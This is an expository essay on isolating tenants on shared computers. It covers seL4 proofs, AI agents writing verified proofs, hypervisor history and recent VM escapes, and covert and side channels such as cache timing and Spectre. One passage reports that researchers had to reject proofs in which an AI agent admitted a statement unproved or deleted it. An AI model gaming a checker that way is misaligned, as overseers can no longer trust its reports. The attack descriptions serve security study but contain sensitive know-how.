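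Correct code can still enforce a poor rule, so the team added proofs about security. *PROMISE* (2026) describes seL4 proofs about access control, information flow and the compiled binary. The access-control proofs show that a program cannot alter data without the necessary capabilities. The information-flow proofs establish a form of noninterference, the requirement that what one tenant observes does not depend on what another does. The proofs about the binary address the old problem of having to trust the compiler.

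The first proof took about 20 person-years. About 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on methods and tools that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years. Bisbey and Popek had guessed that proving the code of their minicomputer, a much simpler device, would take two. If effort grew only in proportion to code size, proving the 60,000 protected lines of Multics would have taken nearly 140 person-years.

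The 2009 proof also assumed that the processor behaved as the team had described it, and that about 600 lines of assembly language, the start-up code and the cache management were correct. Devices that write directly to memory can bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts them, so the team had to trust or disable them. Whoever sets up the system must also hand out the right capabilities. If two tenants are given write access to the same memory, seL4 will let them both use it, and this does not violate its specification.

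The proof leaves out some important cases. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the multicore version of seL4 is still unverified because researchers lack adequate frameworks for reasoning about programs that run at the same time. The information-flow proofs also do not cover what one program can learn from how long its own operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) deals with time protection, which is meant to prevent such leaks, and with the gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it.

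### What AI has done to the cost

Language models were at first poor at this kind of proof. GPT-4 proved only about 20 per cent of one set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40 per cent of the theorems had one-line proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about swapping two capabilities, which the models failed to prove even after the researchers gave them the proof assistant's error messages over several rounds.

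The models of late 2025 were much better, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes them as having crossed a threshold in formal proof. The work suits them because nobody has to trust what they write. A small, conventional program checks the proofs and rejects bad ones, however many a model proposes. Like a reference monitor, the checker lets people use something untrusted by inspecting everything it submits.

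In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent submitted proofs to the proof assistant Coq for checking and revised them after each rejection, up to thirty times. It proved every result the researchers had selected, without help from a Coq expert. To prevent cheating, the researchers' software also rejected proofs in which the agent had used Coq's command for accepting a statement unproved or had deleted the statement it was supposed to prove.

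*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (September 2026) reports the verification of a whole kernel, that of xv6, a small operating system that MIT developed for teaching. The two authors directed Claude agents with 6,058 prompts, and the agents worked a total of 2,153 hours, roughly one person's working year. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about $1.40 per hour of agent work, and the authors also rented several cloud computers. The proofs cover the compiled kernel running on a formal model of the RISC-V processor, so they do not rely on the compiler being correct.

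The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the $3,000 leaves out the authors' time, xv6 is a teaching system, and its proof does not establish the same security properties. Even so, those differences are too small to explain the whole gap between $3,000 and 20 person-years. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, measured the human labour more directly. AI agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption and secure-connection protocols, with 20 to 40 times less spending on supervision than comparable verification by hand. An automatic prover checked 49,280 conditions, but tests against known answers, trials with other software and human review revealed some defects it had missed.

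A proof checker cannot verify that the specification is right. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully as proofs become easier to produce, and warns against letting AI write both the specification and the proof without special care. The CTSS password leak shows what can go wrong. A proof that the text editor worked correctly would have assumed one user per directory. It would have remained valid after Corbató allowed the exception, but it would no longer have applied to the system directory.

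## Virtual machine monitors and cloud computing

Most tenants want to run an ordinary operating system, and nobody has proved one correct. A virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, runs each tenant's operating system, known as the guest, in a separate virtual machine. The guest may have many flaws, but an intruder who takes it over gains only that tenant's virtual machine. Protection between tenants depends on the monitor, which can be much smaller than an operating system because it does not have to provide directories, editors or user accounts.

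When Bisbey and Popek rejected monitors as too complicated in 1973, IBM's customers were already using one.

### Trap and emulate

Creasy (1981), in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System*, recalls that an IBM group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began the work in 1964, just after the company announced the System/360 family of computers. The group expected programmers to write many operating systems for the family. To support them all, it gave every user the machine's full instruction set and handled the sharing in a layer below. CTSS had already done something similar for its batch jobs, interrupting and resuming them without any change to the programs. The first version, CP-40, ran in 1966 on a single modified computer. CP-67 followed for a production model, and VM/370 for the System/370 family in 1972. By 1981, more than 2,500 systems were in operation.

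Like the modified 7094, System/360 had two modes, a supervisor state and a problem state for ordinary programs. Privileged instructions trapped in problem state. In *VM/370*, Seawright and MacKinnon (1979) explain that only the monitor ran in the real supervisor state. Guests ran entirely in problem state, even the parts written to run as supervisors. The monitor recorded each guest's registers and whether the guest would have been in supervisor or problem state on a real machine.

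Arithmetic and other harmless instructions run directly on the processor, at full speed. The monitor takes control only when an instruction traps. For example, on a computer with a relocation register like the CTSS machine's, a guest might occupy 50,000 words of real memory starting at word 200,000. To start a program at the guest's word 30,000, the guest's supervisor issues the instruction that sets the relocation register to 30,000, and the processor traps. The monitor finds from its record that the guest is in its virtual supervisor state, checks that the program fits within the guest's 50,000 words, and writes 30,000 in the record. It then loads 230,000 into the real register and resumes the guest at the next instruction. If a user's program inside the guest had issued the same instruction, the monitor would have passed the trap to the guest's supervisor, as a real machine would.

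This technique is called trap and emulate. VM/370 imitated the hardware closely enough to run a copy of itself as a guest, and IBM tested new versions this way without stopping the real system.

### Which computers can support a monitor

Trap and emulate fails if an instruction that the monitor must handle does not trap. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg turned this into a theorem. They required that programs behave as they would on the real machine, that harmless instructions run directly on the processor, and that the monitor keep control of memory and other resources.

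Popek and Goldberg called an instruction privileged if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) summarises Popek and Goldberg's other definition, that an instruction is sensitive if it reveals or modifies the privileged state of the processor. The theorem states that a virtual machine monitor is possible if every sensitive instruction is privileged.

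The proof compares a real machine with a virtual one. Let *f* translate any state *S* of the real machine into the corresponding state under the monitor. For every instruction *i*, there must be a sequence *i′* under the monitor that gives the same result:

*f*(*i*(*S*)) = *i′*(*f*(*S*))

For a harmless instruction, *i′* is the instruction itself. For a sensitive instruction, which traps, *i′* is the monitor's routine for emulating it. Since each step matches, so does a program of any length.

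The PDP-10, a computer from Digital Equipment Corporation, did not meet the condition. Its supervisor used an instruction called JRST 1 to switch to user mode and start a user's program, and the instruction did not trap in user mode. Under a monitor, the guest's supervisor already runs in user mode, so JRST 1 would start the program without the monitor's involvement, and the monitor's record would still show the guest in supervisor state. If the program then issued a privileged instruction, the monitor would carry it out as if the guest's supervisor had issued it, leaving the guest unprotected from its own users.

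Popek and Goldberg's condition is sufficient but not necessary. They showed that the PDP-10, which fails it, could still support a hybrid monitor, which interprets every instruction that a guest issues in its virtual supervisor state. Interpreting these instructions is slower than running them directly, but it catches the JRST 1 instruction.

Popek and Goldberg's model allowed programs to run at different speeds on the real and virtual machines, so their theorem does not rule out leaks through timing, such as the later cache attacks between virtual machines. The model also had no input or output devices, so the theorem does not cover input and output, which turned out to be the weakest part of VM/370.

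### The redundancy argument

In 1973 Stuart Madnick and John Donovan of MIT suggested that monitors could improve security, and they repeated the argument in 1975 in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*. In a conventional system, a single logical error in the operating system can defeat all protection. A monitor adds a second barrier, because an attacker who wants another virtual machine's data has to defeat the guest system and then the monitor.

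Let *G* be the event that the attacker defeats the guest, and *M* that the attacker defeats the monitor. The probability of both is

*P*(*G* and *M*) = *P*(*G*) × *P*(*M* given *G*)

If the two are independent, the last term is just *P*(*M*). Suppose that over a year an attacker with an ordinary account has a 0.2 chance of defeating the guest and a 0.01 chance of defeating the monitor. The product is 0.002, a hundred times better than the operating system alone. The result changes considerably under other assumptions:

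| Situation | Defeats the guest | Then defeats the monitor | Reaches another tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared operating system, no monitor | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Independent barriers | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Every attacker able to defeat the monitor can also defeat the guest | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Attacker controls the guest from the start | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the third row, any attacker skilled enough to break the monitor can easily break the guest, so the guest adds no protection. The fourth row describes both VM/370, whose users could choose their own operating systems, and public clouds, whose customers administer their own guests. In both rows the monitor is still 20 times better than a shared operating system, but only because I assumed that it was 20 times harder to break.

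Rhode (1975), in *Secure Multilevel Virtual Computer Systems*, warned against assuming without evidence that a real monitor is much harder to break than an operating system. Monitors resemble operating systems and probably share their weaknesses, such as faulty crash recovery, privileged routines that execute a user's code, and routines that cannot handle an unusual series of requests. Rhode thought a monitor's small size would make it easier to certify, but it would still need to be certified.

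### The attack on VM/370

In 1976 C. R. Attanasio, P. W. Markstein and R. J. Phillips reported in IBM's own journal on an attempt to penetrate VM/370. Most of the weaknesses they found involved input and output. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes three of them.

IBM's computers moved data to and from disks and tapes through channels, which were small processors that ran their own programs. A channel had unrestricted access to main memory, and the hardware that translated a guest's addresses did not apply to it. VM/370 therefore had to examine each channel program a guest wrote, translate it into a safe version and start that version for the guest, and the protection depended entirely on VM/370 examining each program correctly.

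One flaw in VM/370 came from its compatibility with OS/360, a popular guest. Some OS/360 routines used channel programs that modified themselves as they ran, so VM/370 let the channel read parts of these programs directly from the guest's memory. An attacker could imitate such a program, wait until VM/370 had checked it, and change the commands before the channel executed them. The altered commands could overwrite any part of the monitor.

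Another flaw was that VM/370's examination assumed each word of a channel program always had the same meaning. Channel commands varied in length, so a program could jump back into the middle of a long command, and the channel would read the same words as a different command. With a carefully built program, a user could read restricted files, deny service to others or take complete control. The third flaw arose from an oversight in checking status codes, combined with the processor and the channel running at the same time, and also gave an attacker control of the system.

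None of these attacks required a flaw in the guest, since users could write channel programs in their own virtual machines. The first flaw undermines the independence assumption even more, because the monitor was weak where its designers had accommodated a guest's unusual behaviour. None of the three cases involved the trap-and-emulate part of VM/370. This partly supports Donovan and Madnick's view that a simple layer is harder to break, but the monitor as a whole was not that simple.

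### The VAX security kernel

Rhode had proposed replacing periods processing with a monitor that ran one virtual machine for each classification level, with all of them in memory at once. The System Development Corporation tried this between 1976 and 1982 with KVM/370, a more secure version of VM/370. To keep at least half of IBM's code, the developers moved that code into a less privileged layer above a new kernel. Many operations then had to pass through both layers, and the system ran at only 10 to 50 per cent of VM/370's speed.

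Digital's attempt began in 1981, when Paul Karger, who had earlier helped break into Multics, and Steve Lipner thought of it. They wanted a monitor that would earn a Class A1 rating, like SCOMP's, and could run Digital's existing operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX, with their applications. The alternative was to imitate VMS on top of a conventional security kernel. Karger and colleagues estimated that this would cost about as much as developing VMS itself, and Digital would have to update the imitation whenever VMS changed.

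Digital's VAX computers did not meet Popek and Goldberg's condition. One instruction, for example, let a program read the processor's current mode without trapping, so a guest could detect that its real mode differed from its virtual one. The team changed the microcode, the low-level program that carries out the processor's instructions, to add a bit that marked when a virtual machine was running. When the bit was set, sensitive instructions either trapped or returned the guest's virtual mode instead of the real one.

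The VAX had four levels of privilege: kernel, executive, supervisor and user. The monitor needed the kernel level, which left three for guest operating systems written for a four-level machine. The team therefore ran both the guest's kernel and its executive code at the real executive level, a technique called ring compression. This removed the barrier between those two parts of a guest, but VMS already let executive code switch to kernel mode at any time, and ULTRIX did not use the executive level.

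Programs controlled a VAX's devices by reading and writing special memory addresses. Simulating every such access would have been slow and complicated, so the team did not imitate input and output exactly. Guests instead put the details of a request in memory and executed one instruction that trapped to the kernel. VMS and ULTRIX needed new device drivers for this, which took a few engineer-years to write. The drivers did not have to be trusted, and the kernel avoided the kind of analysis that had gone wrong in VM/370.

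The team also left out features to keep the kernel simple. Each virtual machine had a fixed amount of memory, and the kernel did not move pages between memory and disk. It also could not run a copy of itself as a guest, although the modified hardware would have allowed it. The kernel still contained 48,785 executable statements, several times the size of seL4. As with SCOMP, the formal proofs were to cover only the design, and Karger and colleagues acknowledged that bugs could remain in the code.

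The kernel ran at 30 to 90 per cent of the speed of VMS on the bare machine, depending on the workload, and about 40 engineers and managers used it on a typical day to develop the kernel itself. It was under evaluation for its A1 rating in February 1990, but Digital cancelled the project because it expected too few sales. Karger and colleagues had already warned that export controls on A1 systems could shrink the market so much that the developer might not recover its costs. The kernel also lacked support for fast networks, which many customers wanted by then.

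### Cloud hypervisors

*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes what the project taught about access control, layering, minimization and assurance. Cloud providers have put most effort into minimization, or reducing the amount of trusted code a tenant can reach.

Most cloud servers use x86 processors, which originally did not meet Popek and Goldberg's condition either. The POPF instruction can turn interrupts on or off for a supervisor, but in user mode it leaves that setting unchanged and does not trap. Researchers at the University of Cambridge released Xen in 2003, which required changing the guest to call the hypervisor explicitly, much as Digital had done for input and output. In 2005 and 2006, Intel and AMD added a guest mode in which sensitive instructions can trap, which let unmodified guests run directly on the processor.

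Xen runs beneath all the operating systems on a server. It leaves most device drivers to a privileged virtual machine called Domain 0, which usually runs Linux. This keeps Xen small, but tenants still have to trust Domain 0, because it can create other virtual machines and inspect their memory. Operators can reduce the risk by moving drivers into separate virtual machines with fewer privileges.

KVM, which is unrelated to KVM/370, has been part of Linux since 2007 and turns the Linux kernel into a virtual machine monitor. The kernel handles the guest's processor and memory, while an ordinary program, usually QEMU, imitates its disks, network cards and other devices. Each guest has its own QEMU process. An attacker who escapes from a guest into that process gets only the process's permissions, which the operator can restrict, but one who breaks KVM itself controls the host's kernel and therefore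 every guest on the server.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Firecracker in 2018 as a smaller replacement for QEMU. It offers only a few devices, including a disk, a network card and a serial console. Its developers estimate that it has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. They wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A companion program restricts each Firecracker process to a short list of system calls. Firecracker still runs on KVM, so it doesn't reduce the amount of kernel code underneath.

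AWS's Nitro system, introduced in 2017, moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards with their own processors. The hypervisor on the main processor uses parts of KVM and does little more than divide up memory and processor time. Administrators cannot log in to it. Like Bisbey and Popek's minicomputer, the cards keep device control outside the shared machine, but Nitro's tenants use that machine at the same time rather than in turn.

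Modern servers also have an input–output memory management unit, which checks the memory addresses that devices use. IBM's channels had no such check. With this unit, a hypervisor can give a guest direct access to a device without examining every command the guest sends to the device. Graphics processors raise further problems because several tenants may want to share one.

### Escapes in 2025 and 2026

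In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware products ESXi, Workstation and Fusion that attackers were already exploiting. The most serious let a guest change data after the host checked it but before the host used it, a problem similar to that of self-modifying channel programs in VM/370. An administrator inside a guest could then run code in the host process that served that guest.

*CVE-2026-27211* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 34.0 to 50.0 of Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor also written in Rust. A tenant could write a false header at the start of a virtual disk, using a format whose headers can refer to other files. When the virtual machine restarted, the monitor inferred the disk's format from the header and let the guest read the host file named there. The guest could trigger the restart itself, but it could read only files that the monitor's process had permission to read.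 Rust did not prevent the flaw, because the monitor handled memory correctly but trusted a header that the tenant had written. Operators can avoid this kind of mistake by specifying a disk's format in advance.

AI models have begun to find such flaws. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes an escape that the security company Calif published in April, in a series that paired frontier models with human experts. The guest connected to its own host through VNC, a system for viewing a screen remotely, and used the connection to view the host program's memory. The demonstration used UTM, an application built on QEMU, on a Mac. Many clouds also use QEMU, but their exposure to a flaw like this depends on which QEMU devices and services they turn on.

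Flaws in KVM itself are more dangerous because it runs in the host's kernel. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed two in the summer of 2026. The first was a race, an error that depends on the exact timing of two simultaneous actions, in the code that imitates a guest's interrupt controller. Kim reported and patched it, according to Kim's *ITScape* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) calls the exploit the first public demonstration of an escape from KVM on 64-bit Arm processors.

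The second, Januscape, affected both Intel and AMD processors and had been in Linux for 16 years. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). KVM could keep using memory after releasing it, when that memory might already hold something else. A guest could trigger this error on its own and corrupt the host's kernel. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those 16 years, which supports the Anderson panel's view that a failure to find flaws is weak evidence of security.

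*New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (Linux Pro Magazine, 2026) quotes Kim as saying that Januscape threatened hosts that accept untrusted guests and offer nested virtualization, such as the large public clouds. Nested virtualization lets a tenant run a monitor inside a virtual machine, as IBM did to test VM/370. The host then has to combine the inner monitor's page tables, which translate memory addresses, with its own. Processors now handle the translation for ordinary guests in hardware, so the old code for combining tables matters mainly for nested ones. Digital had left nested virtualization out of the VAX kernel because it would have made the trusted code considerably more complex.

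Zapscape, a separate flaw in the same area of KVM, dates from July 2020, and Linux developers fixed it on 21 July 2026. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* (2026) explains that the attack on Intel processors works only in some nested configurations, while the public demonstration on AMD needed no comparable condition. The attacker must already have full control of a guest, as every cloud customer does. Operators can install the fixes and turn off nested virtualization for tenants who do not need it. Cloud providers also rent whole servers, at a higher price, to customers who do not want to share.

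## Leaks through shared resources

Even a flawless virtual machine monitor can leak information between tenants, because they share a processor, memory and disks, and one tenant's use of these affects the others. Access checks control which files and addresses a program can use, but not how long its requests take or whether the disk has room for its files. A program can learn about its neighbours from both.

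### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, such as a firm that gives its accounts to a tax program written by a stranger. Access controls can keep the program away from the firm's other files, but it has to read the accounts to calculate the tax. Lampson wanted to confine such a program so that it could not pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong tax calculation, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence for a complaint.

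The tax program could copy the accounts into its owner's directory, or send them to another program that the owner is running. A supervisor can forbid both. Other leaks use things that the system needs. The owner has to see the bill, and its amount can encode a few bits or tens of bits of the accounts. Many systems also refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, which lets the tax program signal without writing anything. It opens and closes a file that its owner is allowed to write to, and the owner repeatedly tries to open the same file, treating each success or failure as a 1 or a 0. The tax program can also signal by computing heavily at some moments and lightly at others, while the owner's program measures how fast the machine responds. Lampson noted that a suitable code would get the information through however small the effect was, though perhaps very slowly.

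Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the supervisor, would be impractical. Lampson proposed instead that the customer decide in advance everything the owner could observe, including the bill and the program's effect on the machine's speed. The supervisor would enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests. He warned that this might be inefficient, and a customer who could accept some leakage might prefer to limit its rate. In a 1975 reply, Steve Lipner, who later helped start Digital's VAX kernel project, concluded that closing the leaks through system load seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance, according to lecture notes from Purdue University.

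### Covert channels and side channels

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for leaks such as a program's effect on system load, but later authors widened it. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) divides covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one program changes something that the system stores, and another reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource, and another measures the effect on its own response times.

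Unix has a storage channel because it does not allow a directory to be deleted while it contains files. Suppose a Secret directory sits inside an unclassified one. A Secret program can put a file in it or leave it empty. An unclassified program then tries to delete the directory and receives one bit from whether the deletion succeeds. Multics avoided this by letting users delete directories that contained files, but existing Unix programs depend on the deletion failing. Gligor saw channels through shared hardware, such as the processor and the memory bus, as more fundamental. These channels will appear however the operating system is specified, as long as programs share the hardware.

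A covert channel needs a deliberate sender, such as a program in which an intruder has hidden code. In a side channel, data leaks without the victim's cooperation and usually without their knowledge. Trustworthy Systems' *Background on Time Protection* gives the example of a routine that compares two pieces of text character by character and stops at the first difference. If a system checks passwords this way, a wrong guess takes slightly longer to fail when its first few characters are right. An observer who could measure those delays could find each letter separately, so guessing a password of eight lower-case letters would take at most 208 attempts, even though there are about 209 billion possibilities.

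### How much a channel can carry

Suppose a scheduler divides processor time into 100-millisecond slices and offers each one first to a program with access to secrets. That program uses the slice to send a 1, or yields at once to send a 0, letting an accomplice's program run instead. The accomplice's program checks the clock to see which slices it missed, and so receives one bit per slice, or 10 bits a second. *Comparing Countermeasures against Interrupt-Related Covert Channels in an Information-Theoretic Framework* (Mantel and Sudbrock, 2007) uses 100 milliseconds, the basic Linux slice, in its examples.

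Other programs disturb the signal. Suppose the accomplice misreads 10 per cent of the bits, 1s and 0s equally often. The useful rate is then well below 9 bits a second, because the accomplice does not know which bits are wrong, and the sender has to spend part of the signal on correcting them. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the highest rate at which any code can get information through almost without error, which he called the capacity. If each bit arrives wrong with probability *p*, the capacity per bit sent is 1 − *H*(*p*), where

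*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy *H* measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit is wrong. It is 0 when *p* is 0 and peaks at 1 when *p* is 0.5, because the received bits are then no more informative than coin tosses. For an error rate of 10 per cent, *H*(0.1) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 10 × (1 − 0.469), or about 5.3 bits a second.

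| Error rate | Capacity, bits a second | Time to send a 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 51 seconds |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 56 seconds |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 96 seconds |
| 25 per cent | 1.9 | 4.5 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 0 | Never |

Noise is a weak defence unless there is a lot of it. The US Defense Department's criteria for secure systems suggested that 100 bits a second was a high rate for a leak, because many terminals ran at that speed. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, objected that a person's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit key, which a leak of even one bit a second would reveal in under nine minutes.

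Fixing the start and length of every slice would close this channel, but it would leave the processor idle whenever a program yields. Mantel and Sudbrock showed that another channel, which uses interrupts, would remain. When a disk finishes a request, it interrupts whichever program is running. A sender can time its disk requests so that the interrupts fall in the receiver's slice and cause delays that the receiver can measure. In one of their examples, a sender could pass on a 12-bit PIN in about a second.

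### Noninterference

Millen first heard of covert channels at a meeting about an experimental security kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He had just proved that the kernel obeyed its access rules. Its designer then explained that a program at a high security level could use up the disk quota, and that a program at a lower level could detect this. Neither program needed to access a file that the rules denied it.

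Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a different kind of rule in 1982, which they called noninterference. User A does not interfere with user B if nothing A does changes what B later observes. To write this in symbols, let *w* be a list of everything that all the users do, in order. Let *purge*(*w*, A) be the same list with A's actions deleted, and let *view*(*w*, B) be what B observes after *w*. Then A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

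*view*(*w*, B) = *view*(*purge*(*w*, A), B)

The disk quota fails this test. Let *w* be "A fills the last free block, then B tries to save a file". B sees an error message. If we delete A's action from *w*, the save succeeds, so B's two views differ.

An access rule applies to each access separately and can cover only the objects on its list. Noninterference compares two whole histories, regardless of how a difference arose, so it covers quotas, file locks and what Millen (*Covert Channel Capacity*, 1987) called "the very error messages that deny access". It also covers timing if B's view includes when each reply arrives, though the version proved for seL4 does not cover timing.

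Rushby (1992) proved in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that access control can still achieve noninterference under certain conditions. Each reply, and each new value that a user's action stores, must depend only on items that the user may observe. Users must change only items that they may alter. If one user is forbidden to influence another, the second must not be allowed to observe any item that the first can alter. The PDP-11 kernel broke the first condition because its replies depended on a count of free disk space that was not on the list of protected items. Designers who rely on access rules therefore have to list everything that can affect any reply.

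Noninterference can also be too strict. In an example of Millen's, a machine stores a single bit, and any command from any of three users flips it. The first user's commands change what the second sees, so noninterference fails. But if the third user is equally likely to issue an odd or an even number of commands, the second learns nothing about the first. In general, the capacity of the channel from the first user to the second is 1 − *H*(*q*) bits per observation, where *q* is the probability that the third user issues an even number of commands. The capacity reaches a full bit if the second user knows or controls what the third does. Requiring noninterference guards against this worst case, which is sensible when tenants can open several accounts.

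Many systems also need some interference. An encryption device has to let the original message affect what goes out on the network, but only through the encryption. Rushby reported in 1992 that the channel-cutting proof he had proposed for separation kernels was subtly flawed, although the technique for proving complete separation still worked with minor corrections. He adapted noninterference to handle permitted channels directly.

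The definition is still in use. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) applies it to AI services whose tenants share a prompt cache, where a quick reply can reveal to one tenant that another has recently sent the same text.

### Finding a neighbour on Amazon's cloud

In a public cloud, side channels are usually a greater concern than covert channels, because two cooperating tenants can exchange messages over the network. To exploit a side channel, an intruder first has to get a virtual machine onto the target's server. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tested whether an ordinary customer of Amazon's EC2 service could do so. They assumed that Amazon was honest and that nobody could break its monitor, a version of Xen.

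The researchers rented hundreds of virtual machines and found that Amazon assigned internal network addresses in a regular pattern, from which they could infer a target machine's type and roughly where it ran. Amazon also tended to put machines started at about the same time on the same small set of servers. In each of 30 trials, the researchers started a target of their own and then, within five minutes, launched 20 machines from another account. In 12 trials (40 per cent), at least one of the 20 ran on the target's server. An attempt cost a few dollars, and the success rate was about the same two days after the target had started.

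From there they could measure activity through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When a neighbour is busy, its data displaces some of the observer's, which then takes longer to read. On EC2 these delays rose with the number of requests reaching a neighbouring web server. On a similar machine in their laboratory, Ristenpart and colleagues detected 95 per cent of the keystrokes typed in a neighbouring virtual machine and timed them to within about 13 milliseconds, with about one false detection every three seconds. The intervals between keystrokes can help someone work out a password.

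They did not recover any encryption keys, and their best covert channel on EC2 carried only about 0.2 bits a second. Their method limited that rate more than the hardware did, since *Understanding Contention-Based Channels* cites rates of up to 100 bits a second on the same service.

Ristenpart and colleagues expected that hiding the network's layout would only slow an intruder. They recommended letting customers reserve servers for themselves. With efficient placement, each customer would pay for at most one partly empty server per type of machine. In a bulletin that September, quoted in a Purdue University document, Amazon acknowledged that the mapping methods could improve an attacker's chances of reaching a target's server. The company began renting out single-customer servers in 2011.

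### Keys from the processor cache

*Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2012) describes a laboratory attack in which one virtual machine recovered a complete decryption key from another. The virtual machines ran on Xen, and the victim used GnuPG, a widely used program for encrypting email. To decrypt a message, GnuPG raised a large number to a secret power, working through the secret one bit at a time. It squared the running result for every bit, and for each 1 it also multiplied. Squaring and multiplying used different code, which occupied different parts of the cache, so a neighbour who could see which parts were in use could work out the secret.

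Xen normally switched between virtual machines every 30 milliseconds, and a decryption took about 200 milliseconds, so the observer would have had fewer than ten glimpses of each one. The researchers found a way to make Xen interrupt the target much more often. Both virtual machines also moved between processor cores, so the observer saw only fragments of each decryption. The researchers used a statistical model to classify the fragments, then combined those from many decryptions. After a few hours they had narrowed a 457-bit secret to fewer than 10,000 candidates, which a computer can check quickly.

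In 2015 Mehmet Sinan İnci and colleagues used one virtual machine on EC2 to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from another, through a cache that all the cores of a processor share.

Programmers can repair the encryption routine by making it perform the same operations whatever the key is. For example, it can multiply after every squaring and discard the result when the bit is 0. If half the bits are 1s, this raises the average from 1.5 operations per bit to 2, about a third more work. But this repair protects only that routine. A neighbour can still observe how busy a web server is, and few programmers would rewrite a whole application so that its memory use never depended on its data.

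### Speculative execution

Those attacks could reveal only what the target's own activity exposed. In January 2018 several groups of researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, which could read memory that the target was not using at the time.

When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value that hasn't yet arrived from memory, a modern processor guesses the outcome and carries on instead of waiting. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program still runs correctly. But any data the processor fetched while guessing stays in the cache, where timing can reveal it.

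Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the time. A program could try to read a value from the kernel's memory, and the processor would briefly compute with that value before the permission check took effect. The check kept the program from receiving the value directly, but the value had already determined which item the processor loaded into the cache. Moritz Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory this way at up to about 500 kilobytes a second, nearly a million times faster than the noisy scheduling channel in the earlier example.

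Spectre influences the processor's guesses so that the target's own code briefly handles data it should not and leaves a trace. Jann Horn of Google used it from inside a KVM guest to read the host kernel's memory at about 1,500 bytes a second, on one combination of processor and software. Foreshadow, which followed in August, let a guest read whatever was in the smallest cache of its processor core, including data belonging to the monitor or to another guest.

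Operating systems dealt with Meltdown by removing most of the kernel from the address tables used while a user's program runs, so the attack could no longer read it. Spectre has no single fix, because processors get much of their speed from guessing. Compilers and processor makers have added ways to block guesses, or clear the record they are based on, at sensitive points. Against Foreshadow, monitors empty the smallest cache before a guest runs and avoid running two tenants on one core at the same time.

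New variants of Spectre kept appearing. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, which affected AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. A guest could read the memory of its own QEMU process on the host at 32 bytes a second, fast enough to find and extract a disk-encryption key in under 20 minutes. Linux now clears the record of past branches before control passes from a guest to QEMU, which slows common workloads by about 1 per cent.

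Also in 2025, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam combined Foreshadow with a weak form of Spectre that developers had considered harmless. They recovered a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. On Amazon's cloud, they obtained some of the host's data but none from other guests, because Amazon's monitor keeps guests' memory out of its own address tables. Providers have repaired these flaws one at a time, and a general guarantee against such leaks is still a research problem.

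### Memory deduplication

Servers often hold many copies of the same data. If 30 guests each load the same 500 megabytes of an operating system, they use 15 gigabytes to store half a gigabyte of information. Memory deduplication removes the extra copies. The monitor looks for identical pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, keeps one, and directs every guest to it. It marks the page read-only, so if a guest tries to write to it, the processor traps and the monitor makes that guest a private copy before the write proceeds. No guest can read or alter another's memory by ordinary means.

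Making the private copy takes time, however. A guest that finds a write unusually slow can infer that the monitor had merged the page, so a neighbour probably has an identical one. According to Zhang and colleagues, Owens and Wang used deduplication in VMware's ESXi to identify the operating system in a neighbouring guest. In 2011 Kuniyasu Suzaki and colleagues showed that a guest could also tell whether a neighbour was running a particular web server.

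Merging also made cache attacks more precise. If two guests share one physical copy of an encryption library, one can tell whether the other has just used a specific line of the library's code. Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner reported in 2014 that they recovered an average of 96.7 per cent of the bits of an RSA key by observing a single signature or decryption.

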